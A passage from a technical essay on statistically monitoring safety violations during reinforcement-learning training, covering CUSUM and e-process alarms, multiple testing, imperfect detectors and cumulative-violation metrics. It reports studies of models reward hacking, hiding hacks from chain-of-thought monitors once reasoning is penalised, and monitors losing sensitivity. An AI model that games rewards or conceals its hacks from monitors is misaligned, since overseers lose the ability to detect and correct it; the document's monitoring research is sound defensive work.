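$$s = \mathbf{1}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}X$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, and reports a deterioration when $s$ is too low. Consider an episode with two independent moments whose rewards have variances of 1 and 100. A drop of 1 in both lowers the plain sum by 0.2 standard deviations. The weighted sum gives the noisy moment a hundredth of the weight, and the same drop lowers it by 1.0. Greenberg and Mannor prove that no test has more power against a uniform drop if the rewards are normally distributed. Without that assumption, the weighted test is still at least as powerful as the plain mean when there are many episodes. A variant for drops that affect only part of an episode sums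 the lowest 90% of the transformed moments.

To set the threshold, the procedure draws episodes at random from the reference set and joins them into an artificial history in which nothing has changed. Drawing whole episodes preserves the correlation within each one. The procedure runs every planned test on that history, including tests over different lookback periods, and keeps the smallest p-value. After many repetitions, the 5% quantile of these smallest p-values becomes the threshold for each test. The chance of any false alarm during the monitored period is then about 5%.

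The experiments involved keeping a pendulum upright, making a two-dimensional robot called HalfCheetah run, and making a humanoid walk. For each task, the researchers trained an agent, froze it and recorded between 3,000 and 10,000 reference episodes. They then changed the environment, for example by raising the penalty for movement, adding noise to the actions, or altering gravity, mass or limb length. For each scenario, they monitored 100 sequences of 30 or 50 episodes, testing 10 to 40 times per episode.

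False alarm rates were close to 5% for all six tests compared, including CUSUM, although 100 sequences can't distinguish 5% from 8%. The new tests detected higher movement costs in every sequence in all three environments, usually within a few episodes, while the plain mean, CUSUM and Hotelling's test (a standard test for several variables at once) mostly missed them. On the pendulum, the plain mean failed to detect the change even when movement cost three times as much. The pendulum's rewards vary up to 100,000 times as much at some moments as at others, so noise hides the change in an unweighted average. In some HalfCheetah scenarios, the standard tests did better with the first 100 moments of an episode than with ten full episodes, because the later moments added more noise than information.

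The weighting can also mislead. With a longer pendulum, most rewards fell but the heavily weighted ones rose slightly, so the weighted tests failed. Running the plain mean, Hotelling's test and the partial-drop variant together with a shared threshold always did nearly as well as the best of the three. For violations, the equivalent of a quiet moment is a family of tasks with a steady rate. A small rise in such a family can be better evidence than a large rise among tasks whose rates always vary widely.

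### When the policy is still learning

Every part of Greenberg and Mannor's procedure depends on the policy being fixed. When it is, the reference episodes show how that policy normally behaves, their covariances stay valid, and the resampling can treat episodes as interchangeable. During training, the reference set would mix episodes from hundreds of policies that the developer never intended to keep.

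A developer could instead use the first part of the run as a baseline, but that estimate would rest on little data, and a small error in it can make false alarms much more frequent. A hundred steps give 20,000 episodes and a standard error of 0.07 percentage points, or about 0.14 with clustering. Suppose the estimate is 1% and the true rate is 1.1%. A CUSUM with the threshold of 6.7 then raises a false alarm about every 1,200 steps instead of every 5,000.

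The early violation rate also doesn't indicate what a normal run looks like later. Deng and colleagues found that a policy that hacked more before training could take substantially longer to reach the point where half its attempts were hacks. They also found that presenting easy problems before hard ones made hacking worse.

Letting the baseline move with the run has the opposite fault, because it can miss even a doubling of the rate if the rise is gradual. In the steady climb from 1% to 2% over 400 steps, the developer might compare the latest 20 steps with the 200 before them. The centres of the two windows are 110 steps apart, so the expected difference never exceeds 0.28 percentage points. That is less than two standard errors, so any rule sensitive enough to detect it would raise too many false alarms.

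A detector may also correctly flag a change that the developer made on purpose. One version of Xu's loan model was retrained every January, and an alarm in 2005 coincided with the first retraining after monitoring began. Reinforcement learning changes the policy at every step, so the developer has to test whether the run departs from what a healthy run would do, rather than whether anything has changed.

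### Reference curves and control runs

Developers have recently tried several ways to define a healthy run, mostly for the loss (the prediction error that training reduces) rather than for violations. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) takes the reference from smaller models. With suitable settings, the loss curves of models of different sizes follow the same path once each is divided by its final value. That value is unknown during training, so *Scaling with Collapse* estimates it by aligning the second quarter of the run with the smallest model's curve. In one large run, the smoothed loss rose suddenly only after 90% of training, but comparison with the reference showed that the trouble had begun much earlier. The cause was a faulty kernel, a low-level computing routine. Once the kernel was repaired and training restarted from before the divergence, the run followed the reference closely.

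Violation curves are less likely to collapse in this way because the onset of hacking varies so much between recipes and seeds, so a simulated reference may be more realistic. Deng and colleagues fitted their simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and predicted the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model to within 11.3%, less than half the error of an estimate from five real runs of the larger model. The range of simulated curves could serve as a band for healthy runs, but only for loopholes the developer already knows well enough to classify.

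*Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) describes a program that can stop a training run. It stops the run when three consecutive evaluations show a loss more than 5% above a reference curve at the same step. Beyond the reference's last measured point, the program interpolates towards a published final value. Comparisons with interpolated points can trigger a warning but not a stop, so from there on the program can stop the run only by comparing it with its own earlier results.

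Requiring three exceedances in a row prevents fewer false alarms than it seems to if evaluations are correlated. Suppose 5% of evaluations in a healthy run are above the band. If evaluations were independent, the probability that any three consecutive ones were all above it would be 1 in 8,000. If each exceedance had a 70% chance of being followed by another, the probability would be about 1 in 41.

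*K2-V2* (2025), the report on an openly documented language model, describes two levels of alarm for jumps in the loss. The first uses a short window and low thresholds to notify staff, and the second uses a longer window and stricter thresholds to restart the job automatically from the latest stable checkpoint. The same division would suit safety violations, because far more false alarms are tolerable when an alarm only sends a message than when it triggers a rollback.

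Other researchers calibrate on control runs, which are complete training runs that stayed healthy. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) applies Page's CUSUM to internal measurements of language models during further training. It branches several runs from a common starting point, sets the thresholds on all seeds but one, and counts false alarms on healthy runs not used for calibration. The measurements moved in different directions depending on how the model was failing, so a detector that checked only the expected direction would misread some failures. A sudden fall in the violation count can also be misread, since it may mean either that the model has stopped cheating or that it has learned to avoid the detector, so falls deserve a separate CUSUM.

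Results so far are modest. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) tested CUSUM, the exponentially weighted chart and a third standard method on models that learn from unlabelled data, in runs where the researchers knew when quality began to decline. The best combinations of signal and method, picked with hindsight, raised an alarm within ten epochs (passes through the data) in only 9 of 26 declines, and also raised alarms in some runs without a decline. Many of the signals kept improving while the model got worse, a problem that changing the alarm threshold can't fix. A direct count of violations at least measures what the developer cares about.

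*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested monitors on 300 training runs, 100 of which failed, for example because reward collapsed. One set of monitors raised a false alarm on about 20% of the healthy runs. If developers had acted on those alarms, they would have lost an average of 17% of the training budget per healthy run. Language models that read the full record of a run detected 22% to 36% of the failures.

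Reading transcripts across steps may work better than reading metrics alone. Wang and colleagues gave a language-model agent the episodes and scores from six runs with planted biases, without telling it what the biases were. The agent compared early and late episodes, formed a hypothesis about the exploit and narrowed down when it began. The best version of the agent found the onset in all six runs, with errors that totaled 120 steps. Monitors that judged each step in isolation missed three of the six. The agent searches a log that already contains the hacking, so it can date a change after an alarm but doesn't replace the alarm.

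Calibrating on control runs also requires many runs. If 20 healthy runs pass without a false alarm, the probability of a false alarm in the next run could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Twenty runs are feasible for a small research model, but for the largest models, a developer has at best a few earlier runs, made with different tasks and a different starting model.

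## False alarms, delay and faulty detectors

A developer can shorten the detection delay of any monitoring rule by accepting more false alarms. The tolerances in the running example, such as one false alarm in 5,000 steps or a 2.5% chance per run, were conventions. A developer who can roughly estimate the harm from a false alarm and from a late discovery can calculate a tolerance instead.

### Setting the alarm level from costs

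Let $A$ be the price of a false alarm, $B$ the harm per step while a change goes undetected, and $\rho$ the probability that a change occurs at any given step. For a CUSUM with an average run length of $g$ and a delay of about $\log(g)/I$ steps, where $I$ is the average rise in its score per step after the change, the expected cost per step is roughly

$$\frac{A}{g} + \rho\,B\,\frac{\log g}{I}$$

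and it is lowest when

$$g = \frac{A\,I}{\rho\,B}$$

Suppose the violation rate has a 20% chance of doubling at some point in the 1,000 steps, or 0.0002 per step. Each step trained after the doubling costs \$5,000, because the developer must discard and repeat it. An alarm pauses the run for an investigation costing \$20,000. With a clustering factor of 3.7, $I$ is 0.21, so the best average run length is about 4,200 steps. The next table compares this run length with other choices.

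| Average run length | CUSUM threshold | Delay | Cost of false alarms per run | Cost of delay per run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 steps | 5.3 | 25 steps | \$100,000 | \$25,000 | \$125,000 |
| 1,000 steps | 6.9 | 33 steps | \$20,000 | \$33,000 | \$53,000 |
| 4,200 steps | 8.3 | 39 steps | \$5,000 | \$39,000 | \$44,000 |
| 40,000 steps | 10.6 | 50 steps | \$500 | \$50,000 | \$51,000 |

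Without any monitoring, the expected loss would be about \$500,000, since a change at a random time leaves 500 steps on average.

The inputs are guesses, especially the probability of a change, because a developer has few comparable runs to learn from. The delay depends only on the logarithm of $g$, so a tenfold error in any one input changes the delay by only about 11 steps. If the harm per step were \$50,000, the threshold of 8.3 would cost about 20% more than the best threshold. Errors that lead to too many false alarms can be more expensive, as the first row shows.

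### From a closer look to a pause

An alarm does not have to stop the run. If the developer has several possible responses, the same formula gives a separate threshold for each, assuming that response alone would end the harm.

| Response | Price | Average run length | CUSUM threshold | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen 5,000 extra episodes from a frozen checkpoint | \$500 | 106 steps | 4.7 | 22 steps |
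| Pause the run and investigate | \$20,000 | 4,200 steps | 8.3 | 39 steps |
| Return to a much earlier checkpoint | \$200,000 | 42,000 steps | 10.7 | 50 steps |

A single extra sample, with one attempt at each of 5,000 tasks, nearly always shows whether the rate has doubled from 1% to 2%, because 2% is about seven standard errors above 1%. If it has doubled, the developer can pause the run at once instead of waiting for the score to reach the next threshold. If sampling barely delays the decision, the expected cost falls from \$44,000 to about \$27,000, including \$5,000 for nine or ten samples that turn out to be unnecessary. Data monitoring committees do something similar when they ask for a further analysis before recommending that a trial stop.

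The sample used to confirm an alarm has to consist of new episodes. The episodes that triggered the alarm contain more violations than usual partly by chance, so counting them again would confirm too many false alarms.

These calculations assume that harm builds up gradually and that the developer can tolerate some of it. Those assumptions don't hold for a single episode in which the model attacks an outside system or copies itself to another computer. The limit for such episodes is zero, so the developer needs no statistical test and shouldn't wait for a second case. The developer should stop the episode and revoke the model's access on the first credible flag, before anyone has confirmed it. A detector that wrongly flags one episode in 100,000 would cause about two unnecessary interruptions among the 200,000 screened episodes of the running example, which is a small disruption.

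A clean record also gives only weak reassurance about such events. If 200,000 independent episodes contain none, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 in 100,000, at 95% confidence. The developer therefore needs to count these events and also to have barriers that work the first time, such as a closed network.

### Fifty behaviors at once

Developers watch for many kinds of violation, and each one adds another chance of a false alarm. With 50 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

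$$1 - 0.95^{50} = 92\%$$

even if the model never exceeds any limit. The same thing happens with change detectors. Fifty independent CUSUMs with an average run length of 5,000 steps each produce a false alarm about every 100 steps between them.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the total probability of a false alarm among the tests. If each of the 50 tests gets 0.1%, the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%, no matter how the behaviors are related. The shares don't have to be equal, so the developer can give credential theft 1% and leave less for minor faults.

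Bonferroni correction delays detection only moderately in sequential monitoring, although statisticians often criticise it for missing real effects. It raises the threshold for an e-process from 20 to 1,000. For a bet on a rate of 2% against 1%, the higher threshold adds about five steps to the delay if episodes are independent and about 18 if they are clustered.

In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced a more lenient approach, which limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. A developer who raises 20 alarms can then accept that one may be false. Their procedure sorts the p-values of $m$ tests from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$, and raises an alarm for the behaviors with the $k$ smallest p-values. The guarantee holds when the tests are independent or positively related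 in a particular way.

The corresponding rule for e-processes needs no such assumption. It sorts their values from largest to smallest and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th value is at least

$$\frac{m}{k\,\alpha}$$

With 50 behaviors and $\alpha$ at 5%, the e-value threshold is 1,000 for one alarm, 500 each for two and about 333 each for three. The method does not require the behaviors to be independent, which is useful because violations are often related. For example, a model that cheats on a test may also misreport what it did.

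The developer can also average the 50 e-processes. The average is itself an e-process, and if it reaches 20, the developer can reject the claim that every behavior is within its limit, but this does not identify which behavior exceeds its limit.

The three methods can disagree about the same data. In the next table, all e-processes not mentioned stand at 0.5.

| Values of the largest e-processes | Bonferroni | False discovery rate | Average of all 50 |
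|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500, 900 and 400 | one alarm | three alarms | 76, alarm |
| 900 and 150 | none | none | 21, alarm |
| ten at 120 each | none | ten alarms | 24, alarm |

The choice of method depends on what happens after an alarm. If any alarm pauses the run, a Bonferroni correction limits the chance of a needless pause. If each alarm only sends a batch of transcripts to a reviewer, controlling the false discovery rate is better because it limits the share of wasted reviews. The average works as a general warning to look more closely at everything.

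When e-processes share a run, each bet must remain fair given everything known about all 50 behaviors, because the developer decides when to stop by looking at all of them. The false discovery guarantee covers the alarms listed when the developer stops, while the Bonferroni guarantee covers every alarm during the run.

False discovery control also has a weakness that matters for safety, because several obvious but minor violations lower the evidence needed to flag every other behavior, which allows more false alarms among them. A catastrophic behavior should have its own alarm rule, separate from the pooled tests.

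### When most flags are wrong

All the tests so far counted violations as though the detector never erred. Suppose instead that it flags 90% of violations (its sensitivity) and 1% of harmless episodes (its false-positive rate), and that 0.1% of episodes contain a violation. On average, 100,000 episodes then divide as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 90 | 10 | 100 |
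| No violation | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The detector flags 1.1% of episodes, eleven times the true violation rate, and only 8% of its flags are correct. It is good by ordinary standards, but harmless episodes outnumber violations so heavily that wrongly flagging 1% of them produces far more false flags than the 90 correct ones.

If the developer knows the error rates, a correction recovers the true rate. Write $p$ for the violation rate, $s$ for the sensitivity, $f$ for the false-positive rate and $q$ for the share of episodes flagged. Then

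$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p) \qquad\text{and so}\qquad p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

In the example, $(1.089\% - 1\%)/(0.90 - 0.01)$ gives back 0.1%. Epidemiologists use this formula, named after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

When violations are rare, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate can make the corrected estimate badly wrong. If the true violation rate is 0.1% and the developer assumes a false-positive rate of 1% when it is actually 1.1%, the corrected estimate is 0.21%, more than twice the true violation rate. If the false-positive rate is actually 0.9%, the estimate is slightly negative. Even if the developer knew the detector's error rates exactly, false flags would still add noise, so estimating the violation rate equally precisely would take nearly 14 times as many episodes as with a perfect detector.

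This detector also roughly doubles the delay in detecting a rise from 1% to 2%. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, assuming independent episodes, a CUSUM with a threshold of 8.5 would need about 110 steps with a perfect detector and about 1,200 with this one, which is longer than the run. For rare violations, lowering the false-positive rate often helps more than raising the sensitivity.

### A human-checked sample

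People can measure the errors by checking a sample. The developer draws some flagged and some unflagged episodes at random, and reviewers decide which contain violations. If $a$ is the share of violations among the flagged episodes and $b$ the share among the unflagged ones, the violation rate is

$$p = q\,a + (1-q)\,b$$

This doesn't require knowing $s$ or $f$ in advance. Checking 500 flags from the example would find about 41 real violations and give an estimate of 0.09% for the first term, with a standard error of 0.013 percentage points.

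The second term is much harder to estimate. Only one unflagged episode in about 9,900 contains a violation, so reviewers who read 1,000 of them will find nothing nine times out of ten. Finding nothing in 1,000 is compatible with a rate of up to 0.3%, three times the true overall rate. Reviewers would have to read about 30,000 unflagged episodes to lower that bound to 0.01%. Checking a sample by hand is therefore a good way to find false flags but a poor way to find missed violations.

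A developer can estimate sensitivity by giving the detector known violations, as Anthropic did when it tested its screening. But the detector may be more likely to miss kinds of violations that nobody has found yet. The developer can also run a second detector on the unflagged episodes, though this works only if the two detectors miss different violations.

Different detectors often miss the same harmful responses. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied Jev, a commercial model that estimates the probability that a response is harmful. In the study, a stronger model reviews only the cases where Jev is uncertain. Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 responses labeled harmful by humans, and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Two other safety classifiers missed 15 and 16 of those 30. If its errors were independent of Jev's, one of these classifiers would have missed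 only about three.

A second detector can also overstate the number of misses. Two people labelled 200 responses from late in training runs that had used Jev's probability as the reward. The final human label was "harmful" for only 13.3% (interval 5% to 23%) of the responses that Jev had confidently passed but a reference classifier had marked as unsafe or controversial. Lee and colleagues conclude that the reference models overstated the level of confident misses seven- to ninefold. The two labellers found ten confidently passed responses that they considered harmful, and even the strongest language models tested flagged at most one of them.

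The human labels were themselves uncertain. Cohen's kappa for the two annotators was 0.21, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators never both labeled a confident miss as harmful. Reviewers in a training run may have an easier task if they are judging whether a model copied a hidden answer, but a developer should still have two people label part of the sample and report how often they agree.

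### Detectors that change during the run

Even well-measured error rates go out of date. With a violation rate $p_t$, sensitivity $s_t$ and false-positive rate $f_t$ at step $t$, the share of flagged episodes is

$$q_t = s_t\,p_t + f_t\,(1-p_t)$$

If false positives are negligible, the rate of flags stays flat when the violation rate doubles and the detector's sensitivity halves. No test applied to the flags alone can distinguish this from a run in which both stayed constant.

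The most visible cause of a false jump in the number of flagged episodes is a new version of the detector. When Jev's maker released a new version, Lee and colleagues rescored 4,324 stored responses for 14 cents and found that the two versions agreed on 98.2% to 99.3% of responses, depending on the dataset. If only 1% of episodes are flagged, even a 0.7% disagreement could nearly double the count or remove most of it. The developer could measure the jump by rescoring stored episodes from the run itself.

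An unchanged detector can also lose sensitivity when the model begins to commit different violations. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, compared the reward hacks of an ordinary open model with those of models first trained to follow a written constitution. All the models had then learned to hack in faulty coding environments. On one of two coding benchmarks, all three language-model monitors, set to a false-positive rate of 2%, caught fewer of the constitution-trained models' hacks, apparently because those models hacked on tasks where hacks are harder to spot. A sensitivity measured on one model's violations may therefore be wrong for another model, or for the same model later in training.

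If the detector supplies the reward, training can shift violations towards the kinds it misses. In the main run in which Lee and colleagues used Jev's probability as the reward, responses that the reference classifier judged harmful but Jev confidently passed fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of all responses to harmful prompts. Across most comparisons, however, these misses made up a growing share of the remaining harm. When the reward was Jev's verdict rounded to 0 or 1, the missed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs. A developer watching only Jev's flags would not have seen that increase. This supports Anthropic's policy of keeping its monitors out of the reward.

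### The Gemini 4 Argon episode

Many detectors rely on the model's written reasoning, in which a model often mentions that it is taking a shortcut. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates the effect of penalising that reasoning during training. The estimate comes from an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. During the run, features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% at the beginning to 36.4% at the end.

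If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number mentioned in the reasoning fell from 89 to 80, while the number not mentioned rose from 11 to 46. A detector that relied on these mentions would have flagged about 10% fewer hacks while the true number rose by about a quarter. A count of hacking-related words would have been even more misleading, because their frequency fell much faster than the number of hacks the model mentioned.

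In a similar run where the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the decline. This comparison covers only two small runs, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a production model.

Detectors that read a model's reasoning can also fail after the model is trained on a faulty reward. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), models learned behaviors that a misspecified reward favored, and a language-model monitor then read their reasoning. The monitor's score was the share of violations it caught multiplied by the share of harmless episodes it passed. It scored at most 0.34, while random guessing can reach 0.25. Most of its errors were missed violations, because the reasoning looked consistent with the intended task. A much more capable monitor raised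 the two versions of the score by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average, so a better detector would not have solved the problem.

### Does detection always get worse?

Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, tested a monitor on checkpoints of two open models that were learning to hack rewards. They inserted an irrelevant remark into a prompt, selected the cases where it changed the model's choice, and asked the monitor whether the model's reasoning revealed the remark's influence. Across the checkpoints, the share of these cases that the monitor detected fell from 75% to 25% for OLMo but stayed between 88% and 94% for GPT-OSS.

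They call the OLMo trend suggestive rather than conclusive, because there were few checkpoints and few cases at each. A fall in the detection rate from 75% to 25% would have a p-value of 0.13 with eight cases per checkpoint, but 0.04 with 12. Being swayed by a remark is also a different behavior from reward hacking, so the result shows only that one kind of detection may deteriorate in one model but not in another.

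Other detectors read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text, so they don't need the model to mention anything. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* built such a monitor using a version of GPT-OSS that did not hack and invented examples written by another model. The monitor then stayed unchanged while the model learned to hack over 360 steps of reinforcement learning. Among 553 responses from the later model, the monitor caught every one that fixed rules had labelled as a hack and wrongly flagged 14 others. In ten of those 14, the model reasoned about an exploit but left it out of its final answer.

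A further test ran the same stored text through models after additional training. Frozen monitors stayed accurate when that training had used a monitor's score to adjust the reward, but raised no alarms when it had penalised the score directly. The test covered exploits that the researchers had anticipated, and replayed text can't show whether a monitor would recognise a new one.

In other experiments, simpler activation monitors, known as probes, performed worse as training changed the model, although the information they relied on usually remained in the model in a different form. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during reinforcement learning on a coding reward, while the score of one refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. That probe detected facts the model was tracking, not violations. In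 *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell almost to chance level within 1,500 further training steps, but a simple linear realignment restored them in all nine cases tested. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) also found that retraining probes after fine-tuning recovered most of the lost performance.

A developer who uses such a monitor should schedule recalibration before the run starts. Replaying a fixed set of labelled transcripts, for example every 100 steps, would reveal a probe that no longer measures the model correctly. Replay is almost useless for a detector that reads only text, because the old transcripts don't reflect changes in the model's writing. That detector needs new human-checked episodes from the current policy. A recalibrated monitor counts as a new detector, so it needs a separate test with its own share of $\alpha$.

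### What an alarm on flags proves

A valid test on flags controls false alarms about the flag rate. To draw a conclusion about violations, the developer has to add assumptions about the detector. Suppose the violation rate is at most $p_0$ at every step, the sensitivity is never above $\bar{s}$, and the false-positive rate is never above $\bar{f}$. The expected share of flags then never exceeds

$$q_0 = \bar{s}\,p_0 + \bar{f}\,(1-p_0)$$

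The developer can bet against $q_0$ with any of the sequential methods. Unless it is a false alarm, which has the chosen probability $\alpha$, an alarm means that the violation rate exceeded its limit at some step or that the detector was outside its assumed bounds, and the developer can't tell which from the flags.

Cautious bounds on the detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate make it harder for the test to detect a rise in violations. If the limit on the violation rate is 1%, and the bounds allow a sensitivity of up to 100% and a false-positive rate of up to 1.2%, $q_0$ is 2.19%. If the detector's actual sensitivity is 90% and its false-positive rate is 1%, the violation rate has to exceed about 1.3% before the flag rate exceeds $q_0$. Detecting a rise in the violation rate to 2% then takes about five times as long as with a perfect detector.

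The developer can avoid most of that loss by having people check every flag and counting only the confirmed ones. In the running example, this detector would produce about four flags per step at a violation rate of 1%, a manageable number. Provided the reviewers don't confirm false flags, the confirmed count can't exceed the number of violations. The developer can therefore test it against the 1% limit without knowing the detector's sensitivity, and an alarm shows that the violation rate itself was too high. The delay in detecting a rise to 2% is about one and a half times that of a perfect detector, plus the time the reviewers need.

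The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence, because it depends on how many violations the detector misses. If the detector's sensitivity drops from 90% to 30%, the confirmed count stays within the limit until the true violation rate exceeds 3.3%. Running the same detector on a frozen checkpoint would not reveal the drop if the current policy commits violations that the old one never did. To treat the absence of alarms as evidence of safety, the developer needs a lower bound on the detector's sensitivity to the current policy's violations, which a count of flags can't provide.

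## Violations over the whole run and safety of the final policy

Published safety figures usually describe the final policy of a training run. A developer can also report the violations by all the earlier policies, as Anthropic did when it based its cheating rates for Mythos 5.1 on episodes from every training step. A run can look good on one kind of figure and bad on the other, and the result also depends on how the developer adds up the violations.

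### Ways to add up violations

Two invented runs show how much the measures can differ. Both have 1,000 steps, 200 screened episodes per step and a limit of 1%. Run A, the running example, has a violation rate of 1% for the first 600 steps and 2% for the last 400. Run B has a rate of 5% for the first 100 steps and 0.5% for the remaining 900.

Let $p_t$ be the violation rate at step $t$, $d$ the limit and $T$ the number of steps. The final-policy rate is $p_T$, and the total count is the number of violations in all episodes. The signed average excess compares the average rate with the limit:

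$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-d)$$

Steps below the limit contribute negative amounts, so they cancel some or all of the excess from steps above it. The positive excess prevents this by counting every step below the limit as zero. Tomilin and colleagues use a version that they call cumulative violation, or CumViol:

$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(\hat{C}(t)-d,\ 0\big)\,dt$$

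Here $\hat{C}(t)$ is the average cost per episode when the researchers test the policy after $t$ simulation steps of training, and training lasts from $T_0$ to $T_1$. Dividing by $d$ expresses the excess as a fraction of the limit. A value of 0.5 means that the excess averaged half the limit over training. For violation rates, the same measure is $\frac{1}{dT}\sum_t \max(p_t-d,\,0)$.

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) defines two measures of how well an algorithm corrects itself. Violation frequency is the share of training rounds in which the average cost exceeds the limit, leaving out the first 30% of training. Time to safety is the number of rounds from the start of a breach until the cost is back within the limit.

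| Measure | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Final-policy rate | 2% | 0.5% |
| Expected total (2,000 at the limit) | 2,800 | 1,900 |
| Signed average excess | +0.4 points | −0.05 points |
| Positive excess (CumViol) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Highest rate at any step | 2% | 5% |
| Share of steps above the limit | 40% | 10% |
| Same share, without the first 30% of the run | 57% | 0% |
| Time to safety | never reached | 100 steps |

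Both runs have the same positive excess, although run A ends at twice the limit and run B at half of it. Their signed averages are on opposite sides of the limit. Leaving out the first 30% of training removes all of run B's time above the limit. Time to safety is undefined for run A because its rate never returns to the limit, so averaging over completed breaches would leave out run A's breach, the most important one.

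None of these figures describes how serious the violations were. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) therefore reports the share of training episodes that exceed the cost limit separately from the average size of the violation in those episodes. A count of flagged episodes doesn't measure severity, because copying one answer and deleting a database each count as one violation. A developer who uses flags can get a similar breakdown by grading violations by severity and reporting each grade separately.

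### When safe periods cancel unsafe ones

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed a standard way to compare safe learning algorithms by reporting the final policy's reward, whether that policy satisfies its constraints, and the cost rate, which is the average cost over all of training. Earlier researchers had often compared cost curves by eye and preferred those with fewer or smaller spikes. Ray and colleagues instead wanted a number that covered everything the agent did, not only its behavior in separate tests. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced the accompanying benchmark, gave the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them.

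The cost rate minus the limit is the signed average excess, so the cost rate also lets safe periods cancel unsafe ones. Run B's cost rate of 0.95% is within the limit, although its first 100 policies broke the rule at five times the permitted rate. A confidence sequence for the running average has the same weakness if the limit applies to each policy.

Cancellation can also happen within an episode. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, point out that a low total can hide one very costly moment if the other moments cost less than their share. They use the positive part at every moment:

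$$C(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(c(s_h^k)-\tau\big)_+$$

where $c(s_h^k)$ is the cost of the agent's situation at moment $h$ of episode $k$, $\tau$ is the threshold for a single moment, and the subscript $+$ replaces negative values with zero.

The positive part tends to overestimate the excess when the developer estimates the rates from small samples, because chance pushes some counts above the limit and others below, and only the ones above contribute. In run A, the true positive excess is 0.4, but calculating it from the raw count at each step gives an expected value of 0.58 if episodes are independent, and 0.84 if violations cluster in one task in 30, as in the earlier pattern. Most of the overestimate comes from the first 600 steps, when the true rate was exactly at the limit.

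Pooling the counts into blocks of 100 steps before taking the positive part reduces these figures to 0.42 and 0.43. But pooling brings back some cancellation. If one step has a rate of 20% and the other 99 steps in its block have 0.5%, the block averages 0.7% and adds nothing to the positive excess. The developer should state the block length with the result and report the worst single steps separately.

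### What bounds on total violations promise

Some algorithms have a mathematical bound on their total violations during training. The bound is usually sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than the length of training. Xiong and colleagues' algorithm has a bound of order $\sqrt{ST}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $S$ is the number of possible situations and $T$ is the number of training steps. If the total grows like $\sqrt{T}$, training four times as long doubles the total and halves the average per step.

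Xiong and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this order in general, because the agent initially doesn't know which situations are unsafe. If all unsafe situations exceed the threshold by at least a fixed margin, the agent can recognise them more easily, and the total stays below a constant however long training lasts.

A sublinear bound limits the total excess but not when the violations happen. If the total over a million moments is at most 1,000, the average excess is at most 0.001 per moment, but the entire excess could fall in the last hour of training. A bound on a signed sum is weaker still. A run that alternates between policies with violation rates of 0% and 2% has a signed excess of zero against a limit of 1%, although half of its policies exceed the limit.

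*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that achieves zero violation, meaning that with high probability every policy used during learning satisfies the constraints. The algorithm has to start from a known policy that satisfies them by a margin, such as a cautious rule-based controller in driving. It then assumes the worst plausible cost for everything it has not yet explored, and tries only policies that would still be within the limits. If no safe policy is known in advance, the algorithm first has to find one, and the total violation is bounded by a constant instead of being zero.

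In *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021) use a similar idea with a learned simulation of the environment, adding a penalty to the predicted cost wherever the simulation is uncertain. They prove that, with high probability, no policy tried during training exceeds the cost limit, provided the environment has a finite number of situations and actions. For larger problems, such as control from camera images, they use an approximation that the proof doesn't cover.

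A third approach guarantees the safety of each update separately. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) presents an algorithm that aims to have a safe policy ready whenever training stops. If the current policy is safe and the algorithm collects enough episodes, the next policy is also safe with a chosen probability. This probability has to be extremely high to ensure that all policies in a long run are likely to be safe. At 99.9% per update, the guaranteed chance that all policies in a run of 1,000 updates are safe is only 37%. Raising it to 97.5% requires a failure probability of at most about 1 in 40,000 per update.

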